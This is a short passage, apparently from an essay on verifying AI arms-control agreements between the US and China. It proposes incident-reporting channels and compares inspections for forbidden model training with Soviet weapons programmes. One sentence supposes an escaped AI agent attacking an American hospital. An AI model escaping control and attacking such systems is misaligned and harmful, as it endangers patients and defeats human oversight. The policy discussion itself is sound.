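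AI agreements could resemble either case, depending on what they cover. If an escaped Chinese agent attacked an American hospital, the hospital's computers would hold some of the evidence, and investigators could compare it with what Beijing reported through the incident channel. The two governments could start now on an agreement to report such incidents. A company training a forbidden model inside its own data centre would be much more like the Soviet weapons programme, and a promise not to train one would need some equivalent of inspectors from the start.
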